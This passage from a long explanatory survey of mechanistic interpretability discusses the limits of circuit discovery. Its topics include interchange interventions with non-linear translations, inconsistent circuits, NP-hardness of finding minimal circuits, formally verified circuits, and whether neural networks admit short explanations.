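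Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test becomes almost worthless. If the translation can be any reversible function, it can match almost any network to any algorithm for the same task, with perfect accuracy on swaps between real inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
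- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

The researchers argue that large language models come close to meeting the first four conditions. The adder breaks the second, because P and Q have the same values for 0 + 1 as for 1 + 0, so no translation, however complicated, could match it to "one without the other".

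The result holds because a powerful enough translation can carry out the algorithm itself, even if the network doesn't. For example, a layer might preserve all the information in a sentence but do nothing useful with it. The translation can recover the whole sentence from the layer's activity, calculate any variable the algorithm needs, and store it as one of the new numbers. After the researcher swaps that number, the translation back can produce activity that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, so the swap works perfectly.

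Sutter and colleagues found that a computer can learn such translations in practice. Using a version of the Mary-and-John task, they tested a simple algorithm on models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible non-linear translation, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

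In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, simpler translations became sufficient as training went on. A linear translation came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had learned the task. So, at least in this case, allowing only linear translations restored much of the test's value.

The theorem proves only that a perfect translation exists, and a computer may not find it from a limited number of examples. In another task, the researchers' flexible translation scored only about 50 per cent for an algorithm that begins by copying the first input, and they suspected that the translation was not powerful enough. In practice, a non-linear translation won't match every algorithm a researcher proposes, but a high score could still come from the network, the translation or both.

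Researchers can't insist on linear translations either, because networks may store some features non-linearly. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, methods with non-linear components were substantially better at locating variables. These methods may have found variables that linear ones miss, or their translations may have computed part of the variables themselves. Applying the same method to a copy of the model with random weights would help to tell these possibilities apart. If the score hardly falls, the original score is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

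Researchers had a similar argument about an older method, which trained small networks called probes to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a larger network's activity. A powerful probe could learn to work out the property itself, even if the larger network never used it. Sutter and colleagues list several proposed remedies, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but they say researchers never settled the question.

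### Different circuits for the same task

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. They looked for two properties a circuit should have if it describes how a model does a particular task. It should be consistent, meaning that largely the same parts matter across examples of the task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms this task more than others.

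Li and Subramani used an automated method to pick the most important 10 per cent of the model's parts for each of 1,000 examples of a task. The task's circuit was the set of parts picked in at least half of the examples. They built circuits from large components (attention heads and whole blocks of ordinary units) and also from the individual units inside those blocks.

| Property | Circuits of large components | Circuits of individual units |
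|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's important parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 percentage points | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of large components were therefore consistent but not specific. Removing a model's addition circuit, for example, might harm addition because the model needs those parts for nearly everything. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were blocks of ordinary units. These shared components resemble the transistors in the 6502 whose failure stopped all three games. Removing them has an effect, but that doesn't show that they have a role specific to one task.

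Circuits of individual units were specific but not consistent. The inconsistency may partly be because examples contain different words, and different units respond to "Mary" and "John". A circuit built from units that recur across examples would then leave out most of what happens in any one example. In the one model where Li and Subramani tried features from sparse autoencoders, the resulting circuits were about as specific as those of individual units and only slightly more consistent.

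The circuits found also depended heavily on the method. When Li and Subramani used two automated methods to find component circuits for the same task, the circuits shared on average only 23 per cent of the components that appeared in either. When they used one of the methods on two different tasks, the circuits shared 56 per cent. From the lists of components alone, someone might conclude that changing the method mattered more than changing the task.

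*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that different circuits don't necessarily represent different mechanisms. The researchers studied a simple copying task in five Pythia models. The model sees a series of unrelated words, such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. The researchers varied how common the words were in the models' training data and extracted three circuits for each of five conditions in each model, 75 in total.

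The method gave very different circuits when the researchers repeated it with new examples from the same condition, either rare or common words. In the largest model, two such circuits shared only 38.5 per cent of all the connections that appeared in either. Circuits from different conditions shared 36.6 per cent. This difference was small but statistically reliable, so the models may use somewhat different circuits for rare and common words.

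Makou and colleagues then tested what the extra connections did by adding those found in only one condition to those that appeared in every condition. The added connections improved performance in the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as in their own, whereas connections specialised for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. On their own, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping activity between conditions also indicated that the models represented rare and common words in interchangeable ways.

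Failing to find separate mechanisms is informative only if the tests could have found them. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy from the prompt, or ignore it and give a memorised answer. The same tests detected the difference in six models that relied on different components for the two rules. They could still have missed very small differences in the copying task, or differences at the level of individual features.

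The study also found that a common way of testing circuits can overestimate their accuracy. Many researchers leave all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components intact, including those that the circuit-finding method did not select. This raised the measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit could appear to explain a model's behaviour because the test had restored most of the connections it was missing.

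Makou and colleagues compare their result to degeneracy in biology, but it doesn't show that each model has one unique mechanism. Good performance across conditions doesn't by itself rule out two different algorithms that both copy correctly. The shared connections and interchangeable activity make a common mechanism much more plausible, and are good reason not to treat every difference between circuits as a discovery. But the researchers did not try to enumerate the algorithms that could describe that mechanism, the way Méloux and colleagues did for XOR, and a single set of connections can still be interpreted in many ways.

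### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation of a network doesn't need to be unique. If people want an explanation in order to predict or control the network, several may serve equally well. Physicists, for example, can describe the motion of a planet with either Lagrange's or Hamilton's version of mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions.

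Critics of interchange interventions warned that swapping activations between inputs can activate a "dormant pathway", a route through the network that it doesn't normally use. The resulting explanation would misrepresent how the network usually works. Defenders answered that the explanation still allowed researchers to predict and manipulate the network. Both sides can be right, because researchers may be able to control a network through a route it rarely uses without learning how it normally works.

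How useful an explanation is also depends on what someone plans to do with it. The two XOR formulas are equally good for predicting the output, but not for predicting what happens when a part fails. If the gate for "A AND B" always outputs 0, "either but not both" gives the wrong answer when A and B are both 1. If the gate for "A AND NOT B" always outputs 0, "one without the other" gives the wrong answer when A is 1 and B is 0. Two explanations that have worked equally well so far may therefore stop being interchangeable when the network or its inputs change, and a safety researcher may be most interested in those cases.

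Researchers could instead make the criteria stricter. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation, so preferring the smallest circuit would not be enough. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states, or to justify every part it leaves out. Given Sutter and colleagues' result, such a rule would also need to limit how complicated the translation can be.

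Researchers can also combine several tests with different weaknesses. They could require an explanation to score much better on the trained network than on a random one, work on new kinds of input, and predict a mistake that nobody had noticed. Gao and colleagues, for example, used their bracket circuit to predict previously unnoticed errors on long lists. No set of tests can guarantee a unique explanation, but each test can rule out some incorrect ones. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims in the field, which would make it easier to see which tests an explanation has passed.

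Toy networks may exaggerate the problem. A large model has to handle far more varied inputs than the four in XOR, and an explanation that fits all of them is harder to find by accident. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, for example, had to fit thousands of sums. Small networks also had fewer explanations when they learned several gates, which supports this view.

Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem goes away in larger networks should explain why. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and examined its last few layers, which were small enough to search. They found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. Attaching any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209. Makou and colleagues' results suggest that many of these circuits might share a mechanism,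 but nobody has tested this.

Rival explanations are easier to tell apart once someone has thought of both. The Clock fitted the scores of Zhong and colleagues' network with constant attention fairly well, so a researcher who had not thought of the Pizza might have accepted the Clock. The Pizza fitted the scores much more closely, which made it clear that the Clock was the wrong explanation for that network.

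## Can the explanation be found in a feasible amount of computation?

Méloux and colleagues could try every possible circuit for XOR because their network had only six hidden units. Larger networks have too many possible circuits to try them all, so researchers use programs that test a tiny fraction of them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether any program could do much better. They used computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

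Their central query takes a trained network, one input and a size limit. The task is to find a set of neurons, no larger than the limit, that gives the same output as the whole network on that input when all other neurons are silent, or to report that no such set exists. They call such a set a sufficient circuit. In the two-unit adder from the beginning, unit P alone is sufficient for 1 + 0 because Q is already zero on that input, but 1 + 1 requires both units.

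Suppose the network has 1,000 neurons and the limit is ten neurons. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons from 1,000, so a computer that tested a billion sets a second would need more than eight million years to test them all.

A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. Engineers who want the cheapest road network linking 20 towns, with no loops, also have about 2.6 × 10²³ layouts to choose from. But they can find the cheapest by repeatedly adding the cheapest road that joins two towns not yet connected, finishing after 19 roads. To show that finding circuits is hard, Adolfi and colleagues had to show that such a shortcut is unlikely to exist.

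### Friends and neurons

They did this with a reduction, which is a recipe for turning any case of one problem into a case of another. One of their reductions starts from an old puzzle in which you are given a list of people, told which pairs are friends, and asked to find a group of a certain size whose members are all friends with each other. Computer scientists call such a group a clique.

To look for a clique of four, the recipe builds a network with one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair of friends, and one output neuron. The input neuron activates every person's neuron. A pair's neuron activates only if both friends' neurons are active. The output neuron activates only if at least six pair neurons are active, because four people form six pairs. The full network therefore outputs 1 as long as there are at least six friendships.

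A sufficient circuit of at most 12 neurons has room for ten besides the input and output neurons. At least six of these must represent pairs of friends, so at most four can represent people. Four people form only six pairs, so all four must be friends with one another. Finding such a circuit is therefore equivalent to finding a clique of four people.

The same recipe works for cliques of any size, so a fast method for finding circuits would also find cliques fast. "Fast" here means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. The clique problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The circuit problem is therefore NP-hard too. After decades of searching, computer scientists have found no fast method for cliques, and most think none exists, though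 nobody has proved it.

Some NP-hard problems are still manageable when a particular quantity stays small, because the explosive part of the work depends only on that quantity and not on the size of the whole problem. These problems are called fixed-parameter tractable. Finding a circuit by trying every set of neurons of a given size doesn't meet this standard, because doubling the size of the network multiplies the number of sets by about a thousand for sets of ten neurons and by more than a million for sets of 20. With a fixed-parameter tractable method, doubling the network would multiply the work by the same modest factor whatever the size of the circuit.

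Adolfi and colleagues showed that the circuit problem is very unlikely to have such a method, even if the network has few layers and small weights and the circuit is small. The friendship network makes this easier to believe, because it has only two hidden layers however many people are on the list, and all its weights are 0 or 1. Limiting both the number of layers and their width would help, but only because the whole network would then be small.

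Another way around NP-hardness is to accept a nearly right answer. A problem is inapproximable, for a given standard of closeness, if no fast method can guarantee an answer that close. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and methods that come within any percentage the user chooses, taking longer for closer answers. They also ruled out three kinds of method that may occasionally fail, including those that are always fast and give wrong answers in only a small number of cases. All these results, like NP-hardness itself, depend on certain widely believed conjectures being true.

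### Hard questions and easy ones

They then analysed other questions that researchers ask about networks. The table gives the main results. "One input" can also mean a fixed list of inputs if the query requires one.

| What the researcher wants to find | For one input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit within a size limit | Hard | Harder |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
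| A small set that changes the output when fixed at a chosen value (clamping) | Hard | Hard |
| A small set whose patched activity carries over another input's output | Hard | Hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not to another | Easy | Open |
| A quasi-minimal circuit | Easy | Open |

Silencing neurons one at a time is easy, but this kind of ablation misses redundant parts, and the number of runs grows quickly if researchers test combinations. Jonas and Kording's test of the 6502, which in these terms is clamping, needed only one run per transistor for each game. Testing every pair of transistors would have taken about 6.2 million runs per game, and every set of three about 7.2 billion.

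Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder than finding one that works on a single input. To check a proposed circuit on one input, a researcher runs the circuit and the network once each and compares the results. But a network with 100 on-off input units has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs, so even checking a proposed circuit on all of them seems to be hard. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why some circuits match a network on the test data but not on other inputs. Unit P, for example, gives the adder's correct output on only three of the four possible inputs.

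Explaining a model's general behaviour can be easier than explaining a single output. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies explanations made of input features, such as the pixels of an image, rather than neurons. Each explanation is a set of features that, when held fixed, makes the model's prediction likely to stay the same as the other features vary. Finding a set with no unnecessary features is NP-hard for a single prediction, but a fast method exists if the set only has to do well on average over a fixed collection of data.

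The reason is that adding a feature never lowers the average, though it can lower the figure for a single case. Suppose a model classifies a feverish patient as healthy. Holding only the fever fixed makes the model less likely to predict "healthy" than holding nothing fixed, and it may take several more features to make that prediction likely again. The average never drops in this way, so a program can discard features one by one without missing a better set that it would reach by discarding more. How hard it is to find an explanation therefore depends a good deal on what researchers ask for.

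Finding neurons that respond to one group of inputs is easy because a program only has to record each neuron's response to every input and compare the responses. But a selective response is weak evidence of what a component does, as the transistors tuned to brightness showed.

### Why a weaker kind of circuit is easy to find

The other easy entry in the table is a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal stops the circuit from working. The other neurons may or may not be necessary.

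To find one, we can put the network's neurons in any order and imagine removing them one at a time. The network gives the right output with no neurons removed and no output with all of them removed, so at some point removing a single neuron must change a right output into a wrong one.

A program can find such a point without trying every step. In a network of 1,000 neurons, it first removes 500. If the output is still right, a change must lie between 500 and 1,000 removals; otherwise, one must lie between 0 and 500. Each test halves the interval, so ten tests are enough. If the network works after 612 removals but not after 613, the 388 neurons left after 612 removals form a quasi-minimal circuit, and the 613th neuron removed is its breaking point. The proof in Adolfi and colleagues' appendix uses this procedure. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the network's size, and each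 test takes roughly one run of the network.

The output may change from right to wrong several times along the way, and the program finds only one of these changes. Removing neurons in a different order could lead to a much smaller circuit. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using the weights or other clues to remove unpromising neurons first, but this doesn't guarantee a small circuit.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a toy network to show that quasi-minimality is a weak requirement. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components, which compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. It combines all six with XOR. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so the duplicates cancel and the output is x₂.

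| Standard | What it requires | Example in the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is a breaking point | Components 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Every component is a breaking point | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller selection from the circuit works | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit exists anywhere in the network | Component 1 |

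Components 1, 2 and 3 pass the second standard because removing any one of them causes an error. Removing both 2 and 3 causes no error, because they cancel each other out. Even the whole network is quasi-minimal by the first standard, because removing component 1 breaks it.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular circuit-finding programs succeed because they solve this easier problem. Their example is a 2023 program by Arthur Conmy and colleagues that goes through a network's components and removes each one that has little effect on the output. It is fast, so it is unlikely to solve an NP-hard problem in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why such programs often produce useful circuits, and why those circuits tend to contain unnecessary parts and vary with the program's settings.

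That explanation is plausible, although the paper doesn't test it with experiments. It may also understate what simple programs can do. Hadad and colleagues prove that a program that keeps going through the components until it can't remove any more always ends with a locally minimal circuit. For 1,000 components, this takes up to about 500,000 tests instead of ten, which is still manageable when each test is quick. The NP-hardness result covers circuits within a size limit. Adolfi and colleagues list as an open problem how hard it is to find a minimal circuit of any size.

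### Experiments in a lifetime

The first results of this kind were about brains. In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) imagined a neuroscientist who has an animal's complete connectome and can record, stimulate or silence any set of its neurons. The animal has learned a task, such as recognising a smell, and in each experiment it either performs the task correctly or doesn't.

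Ramaswamy posed six questions that someone with a comprehensive understanding of the circuit should be able to answer quickly. Three are about sets of neurons that are sufficient for the behaviour, such as finding the smallest one. The other three are about neurons that are necessary for it, such as finding those that belong to every sufficient set. He concluded that, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, any general method for answering any one of these questions will in some cases need a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

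His proof also uses reductions, turning a known hard problem into a neural circuit simple enough for a computer to simulate. A method that needed only a few experiments would therefore lead to a fast program for the hard problem. This rules out only methods for which the work required grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons. Ruling out all methods with slower than exponential growth requires a stronger assumption.

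The distinction hardly matters for most animals, because even one experiment per neuron would take too long. Ramaswamy points out that most animals have more neurons than seconds in their lives. A person has about 86 billion neurons and lives for about 2.5 billion seconds, so at one experiment a second, testing each neuron once would take about 34 lifetimes.

The roundworm is an exception, with only 302 neurons and a life of a few weeks. Researchers can also divide the work among many worms, as Randi and colleagues did, because every worm has the same neurons. Ramaswamy assumed that each animal needs its own explanation, which is more reasonable for a mouse. But dividing the work doesn't help much with large combinations of neurons, because even the worm has about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of ten.

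*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about finding the circuit that produces a response to a stimulus. It proves that this problem is computationally hard to solve or approximate, even when researchers have a complete map and can observe and alter everything. Jonas and Kording had used the 6502 to argue that more data would not be enough. These proofs support that conclusion for a different reason, because finding the right set of neurons would be hard even with perfect data.

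*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, written by the same three researchers a year before the 2025 results, makes the same argument about artificial networks. It calls it "folklore" that complete access to these networks offers a shortcut to understanding them. Access makes each experiment faster, but even a thousandfold speedup makes little difference to a search through 10²³ combinations.

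### Are real networks as hard as the worst case?

NP-hardness describes the worst case. No fast method works for every network, but one could still work for nearly all the networks that anyone cares about. The friendship network was constructed only for a proof, and there is no particular reason to expect a language model to contain anything like it.

Ramaswamy acknowledged this, but found it worrying that the hard circuits in his proof look simple. He thought it natural to expect circuits that perform more complex computations to be at least as hard to understand. This doesn't follow, because a simple circuit designed to encode a difficult puzzle may be much harder to analyse than a complicated one that evolved or learned to do something useful.

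Real networks may also have a structure that makes the search easier. Suppose 1,000 neurons form ten modules of 100, and a circuit needs one neuron from each module. If the modules interact strongly, there are 10²⁰ combinations to consider. If they are nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense, and a researcher can test each one separately, 1,000 tests are enough.

Redundancy would also make a sufficient set easier to find. If one in every million sets of ten neurons were sufficient, random guessing would find one after about a million attempts. But the network would then contain about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ sufficient sets, and each might lead to a different explanation. Adolfi and colleagues note this trade-off in their appendix.

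They accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. Experimenters' programs keep returning circuits that are unfaithful, unnecessarily large, or different from one method to the next. If the networks were easy cases, general-purpose programs should do better.

This is some evidence, but there are other explanations for the failures. The programs may be poor, and some of the disagreement between them comes from how researchers silence the rest of the network and measure the result. Makou and colleagues also found that very different circuits can belong to one mechanism. The theorem that rules out methods with only a small number of wrong answers doesn't settle the question either, because it counts errors among all possible networks, and training produces only a tiny and unusual part of these.

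Researchers also have good tools for some NP-hard problems. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, for a single input, the sufficient-circuit problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. A computer can efficiently translate any such problem into the question of whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. After decades of improvement, programs that answer such questions often solve large practical cases, although the worst cases can still take too long. If another widely believed conjecture is true, there is no efficient translation of this kind for circuits that must work on every possible input.

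Some hard questions also become manageable when researchers narrow them. One is whether a behaviour survives removing any combination of neurons from a given list. A list of 20 neurons gives about a million combinations to test, however large the rest of the network is. The three name mover heads and eight backup heads in GPT-2 small give only 2,048 combinations for any one sentence. But researchers have to draw up the list first, and they won't test any part they leave off it.

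### Circuits with a proof

Hadad and colleagues have shown how far this approach can go in practice. They wanted to prove that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's for every image in a region, such as all those that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. Most researchers test a circuit only on a sample of inputs, so they might miss an error that a slight change to one of those inputs would reveal. No sample could cover the whole region, because it contains infinitely many images.

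To get this proof, they join the circuit and the full network into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. They use a program called a verifier, which calculates limits on how far the two outputs can differ anywhere in the region. If the limits are within the tolerance, the circuit passes. The search starts with the full network, tries removing each component in turn, and leaves it out only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still passes.

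They tested this on small image networks. The components were single neurons in the networks for handwritten digits and groups of neurons, called filters, in the networks for other images. The table compares the circuits with those the same search found by testing sample images.

| Images | Size when sampled | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Size when proved | Average time for the proved circuit |
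|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits hold across the region, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The sampled circuits took less than a second each, but most failed on at least one image close to those they had passed on. This is a serious reason to doubt ordinary tests, although the failures may involve images that nobody would meet in practice.

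Hadad and colleagues also required a circuit to work when the rest of the network had any activity that images in the region could produce, rather than only when it was set to zero or an average. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or averages met this requirement. All the circuits found with the verifier met it, and each took three to 90 minutes to find.

A single pass through the components provably gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, because a component that the program can't remove early on will still be necessary when the circuit is smaller. The toy XOR network doesn't have this property, since component 1 works alone but fails when component 2 is added.

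Hadad and colleagues give conditions that guarantee the property. One is that any mixture of activity from two inputs must be activity that some real input could produce. The two-unit adder fails this condition because patching gave it P = 1 with Q = 1, a combination that no input produces. Many trained networks probably fail it too, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

To look for the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues searched for small sets of components whose removal breaks the network. When the property above holds, every working circuit must include at least one component from each of these sets. If the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4}, for example, a circuit needs at least two components, and the only candidate of that size is {2, 4}. The size of the smallest such combination is therefore a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. Finding that combination is itself an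 NP-complete problem, but existing solvers often handle it quickly. In some runs, the circuit from the simple search was the same size as this lower limit, which proves that no smaller one exists.

These successes support the view that an NP-hard problem can still be solved in practice, at least for small networks. The circuits had between about five and 66 components, and the researchers looked only for breaking sets of up to three. A circuit with 60 components has 36,050 sets of up to three. The units in a single layer of GPT-3 form about 20 trillion sets of three, and the program might have to run the verifier on each one. Verification is also difficult in itself, and Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers are still limited for the most advanced models. They expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

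Researchers can avoid much of the search if they already have a good idea of what the circuit should be. Adolfi and colleagues suggest queries that start partly from a hypothesis about how the network works, instead of a blind search through its neurons. Wang and colleagues had such a hypothesis for their sentences about Mary and John. Checking a proposed circuit on one sentence takes one run of the circuit and one of the full model, no matter how many other candidate circuits there are.

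## Is there a short explanation to find?

Even a search with unlimited computing time can find a short explanation only if one exists. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that there may not be one for networks with broad abilities. Kording had run the microprocessor experiment with Jonas two years earlier. The 2019 argument starts by comparing a trained network with the program that trains it. The program for an image classifier can take fewer than 100 lines of code, and students learn to understand it in a course. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it distinguishes a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights themselves.

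### Three rules for tic-tac-toe

The argument starts from the test of brevity: people understand what they can state compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, but no short set of rules is enough to play it well. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because Go has a long tail of useful rules. A player who has learned any small number of them still has a lot to gain from the rest, so a program that keeps only the best few plays badly.

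A system that deals with the world as well as a person does must contain, in some form, more information than a summary short enough to grasp could hold. In this respect the world is more like Go than tic-tac-toe. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know a good deal about most of them. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so a system has to store each one. Lillicrap and Kording allow for exceptions where the world is simple, such as the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when we move our heads.

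They conclude that a short explanation would describe how the system learns. Engineers can write down a network's architecture, objective and learning rule in a few equations, and they can point to the data without reading it all. They also use this knowledge to build different networks.

Lillicrap and Kording think the same is probably true of brains. Human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, which limits what a person can inherit. The real figure must be far lower, because DNA is highly redundant and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Even 6 billion bits is less than a tenth of a bit for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so genes can't specify the connections one by one. They can only supply general rules for growth and learning, and the rest has to come from experience. Still, 6 billion bits would fill several hundred thousand pages of text, so this limit doesn't guarantee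 that the inherited part is short enough to understand.

Neuroscientists who hope for a short description of the brain's activity sometimes compare it to a gas, but Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison. We can predict and control what a gas does from its temperature and pressure, without listing the state of every molecule. But gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose all trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique, and its state may depend on events as far back as the animal's birth.

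These differences are a good reason to distrust averages over neurons, and the averaged signals from the 6502 were uninformative. But a summary doesn't have to be an average. The transistors in an adder aren't interchangeable either, yet "it adds" accurately describes what they do together. In the fly's compass, one angle summarises the activity of a ring of neurons.

### Facts and the machinery that uses them

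Lillicrap and Kording also argue that no compact model could do what a brain does in a world that has no compact description. This is convincing if the model has to replace the brain, since a model without any facts about balloons could not answer questions about them. It is less convincing if the model only has to explain how the brain works. A telephone directory is hard to shorten, but two sentences are enough to explain how to look up a number. Similarly, Wang and colleagues could describe how GPT-2 small predicts who got the drink without listing every name the model has learned.

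Go is a harder case, because a strong program's knowledge doesn't seem to be a list that a separate procedure reads from. Even so, a partial description can answer a particular question. For example, a group of stones that encloses two separate empty spaces is safe from capture unless its owner fills one of them. Someone who knows only this will lose most games, but can still tell that such a group is safe. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a lossy model of how the brain moves the eyes could help predict eye movements.

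A network can also learn a compact description when its subject has one. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. One is binding energy, which physicists have approximated since 1935 with a five-term formula. The networks arranged the numbers along a helix, and a few directions in their activity were enough to recover most of their accuracy. Lengthening the helix shifted all the predicted energies by a constant amount, which the researchers compare to the formula's first term. Increasing its radius had an effect like that of another term. The researchers already knew the formula and fitted the helix to the part of the data that looked most like one, which weakens the evidence that an unknown theory could be discovered this way.

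Studying the learning rule is also limited, because it doesn't reveal what a particular network has learned. The modular-addition network is an example. Its training data is a random sample of the sums, so the whole training recipe, including the starting random numbers, would fit on a page or two, and a computer could use it to recreate every weight. The recipe is a short and exact description of the network, but someone who read it would not find the circles in it, or learn that a small change to it can produce the Pizza instead of the Clock. For a language model, the recipe also includes more text than anyone could read.

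### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure how short an explanation is and how much it leaves out. The method uses the explanation to prove that a network answers correctly on at least a certain share of its inputs. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but no proof needs to be longer. At the other extreme, a guarantee of "at least 0 per cent" takes no work. A good explanation should lead to a proof much shorter than brute force, with a guarantee close to the true accuracy.

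They tested this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head and no ordinary units. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. The explanation is that the head attends most to the largest number and copies it. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets the most attention even when the next largest is close to it.

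One proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. This means a network must be right on the list 10, 50, 30, 20 if it is right on all the simpler lists with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number from the list. Two of these are 10, 50, 10, 20 and 30, 50, 30, 20. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the number of possible values rather than the fourth power, hence the name "cubic proof". An even shorter, sub-cubic proof also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. It groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them.

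| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof needs 16 times less arithmetic again, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. Among the proofs that simplified the attention in this way, the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks whose attention depended more purely on size. So a more faithful explanation tended to give a better guarantee without a longer proof.

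These proofs assume that the unexplained parts behave in the worst possible way, whereas most tests of a circuit set those parts to zero or to an average. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can use this method to judge how accurate and simple a mechanistic explanation is, even if they found the explanation by another method.

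The worst-case assumption also causes the main difficulty. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proofs further by approximating each of the tables of weights that determine the attention. Each approximation introduced a small error, but the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the most harmful way, which made the guarantee worthless. Suppose a calculation has ten steps, each of which may be off by 10 per cent. If every step is 10 per cent too high, the result will be almost 160 per cent too high. If the errors are independent, they will mostly cancel, and the result will typically be off by about 30 per cent. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the approximation errors don't build up in a network.

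### What happened with other networks

Ordinary units are harder to summarise, and the first networks had none. Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues had described these units' inputs and outputs during modular addition, but they had checked this by running the sums. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained the step in between for networks that use the Pizza method. Each unit in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate the whole area, which gives the score the algorithm needs.

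Mathematicians have standard ways to bound the error of such an approximation, so Yip and colleagues could get a useful bound from the weights without trying every pair of inputs. They also found that the networks use extra frequencies, twice the main ones, to compensate for the Pizza's weakness on opposite inputs. This was missing from the earlier, shorter account.

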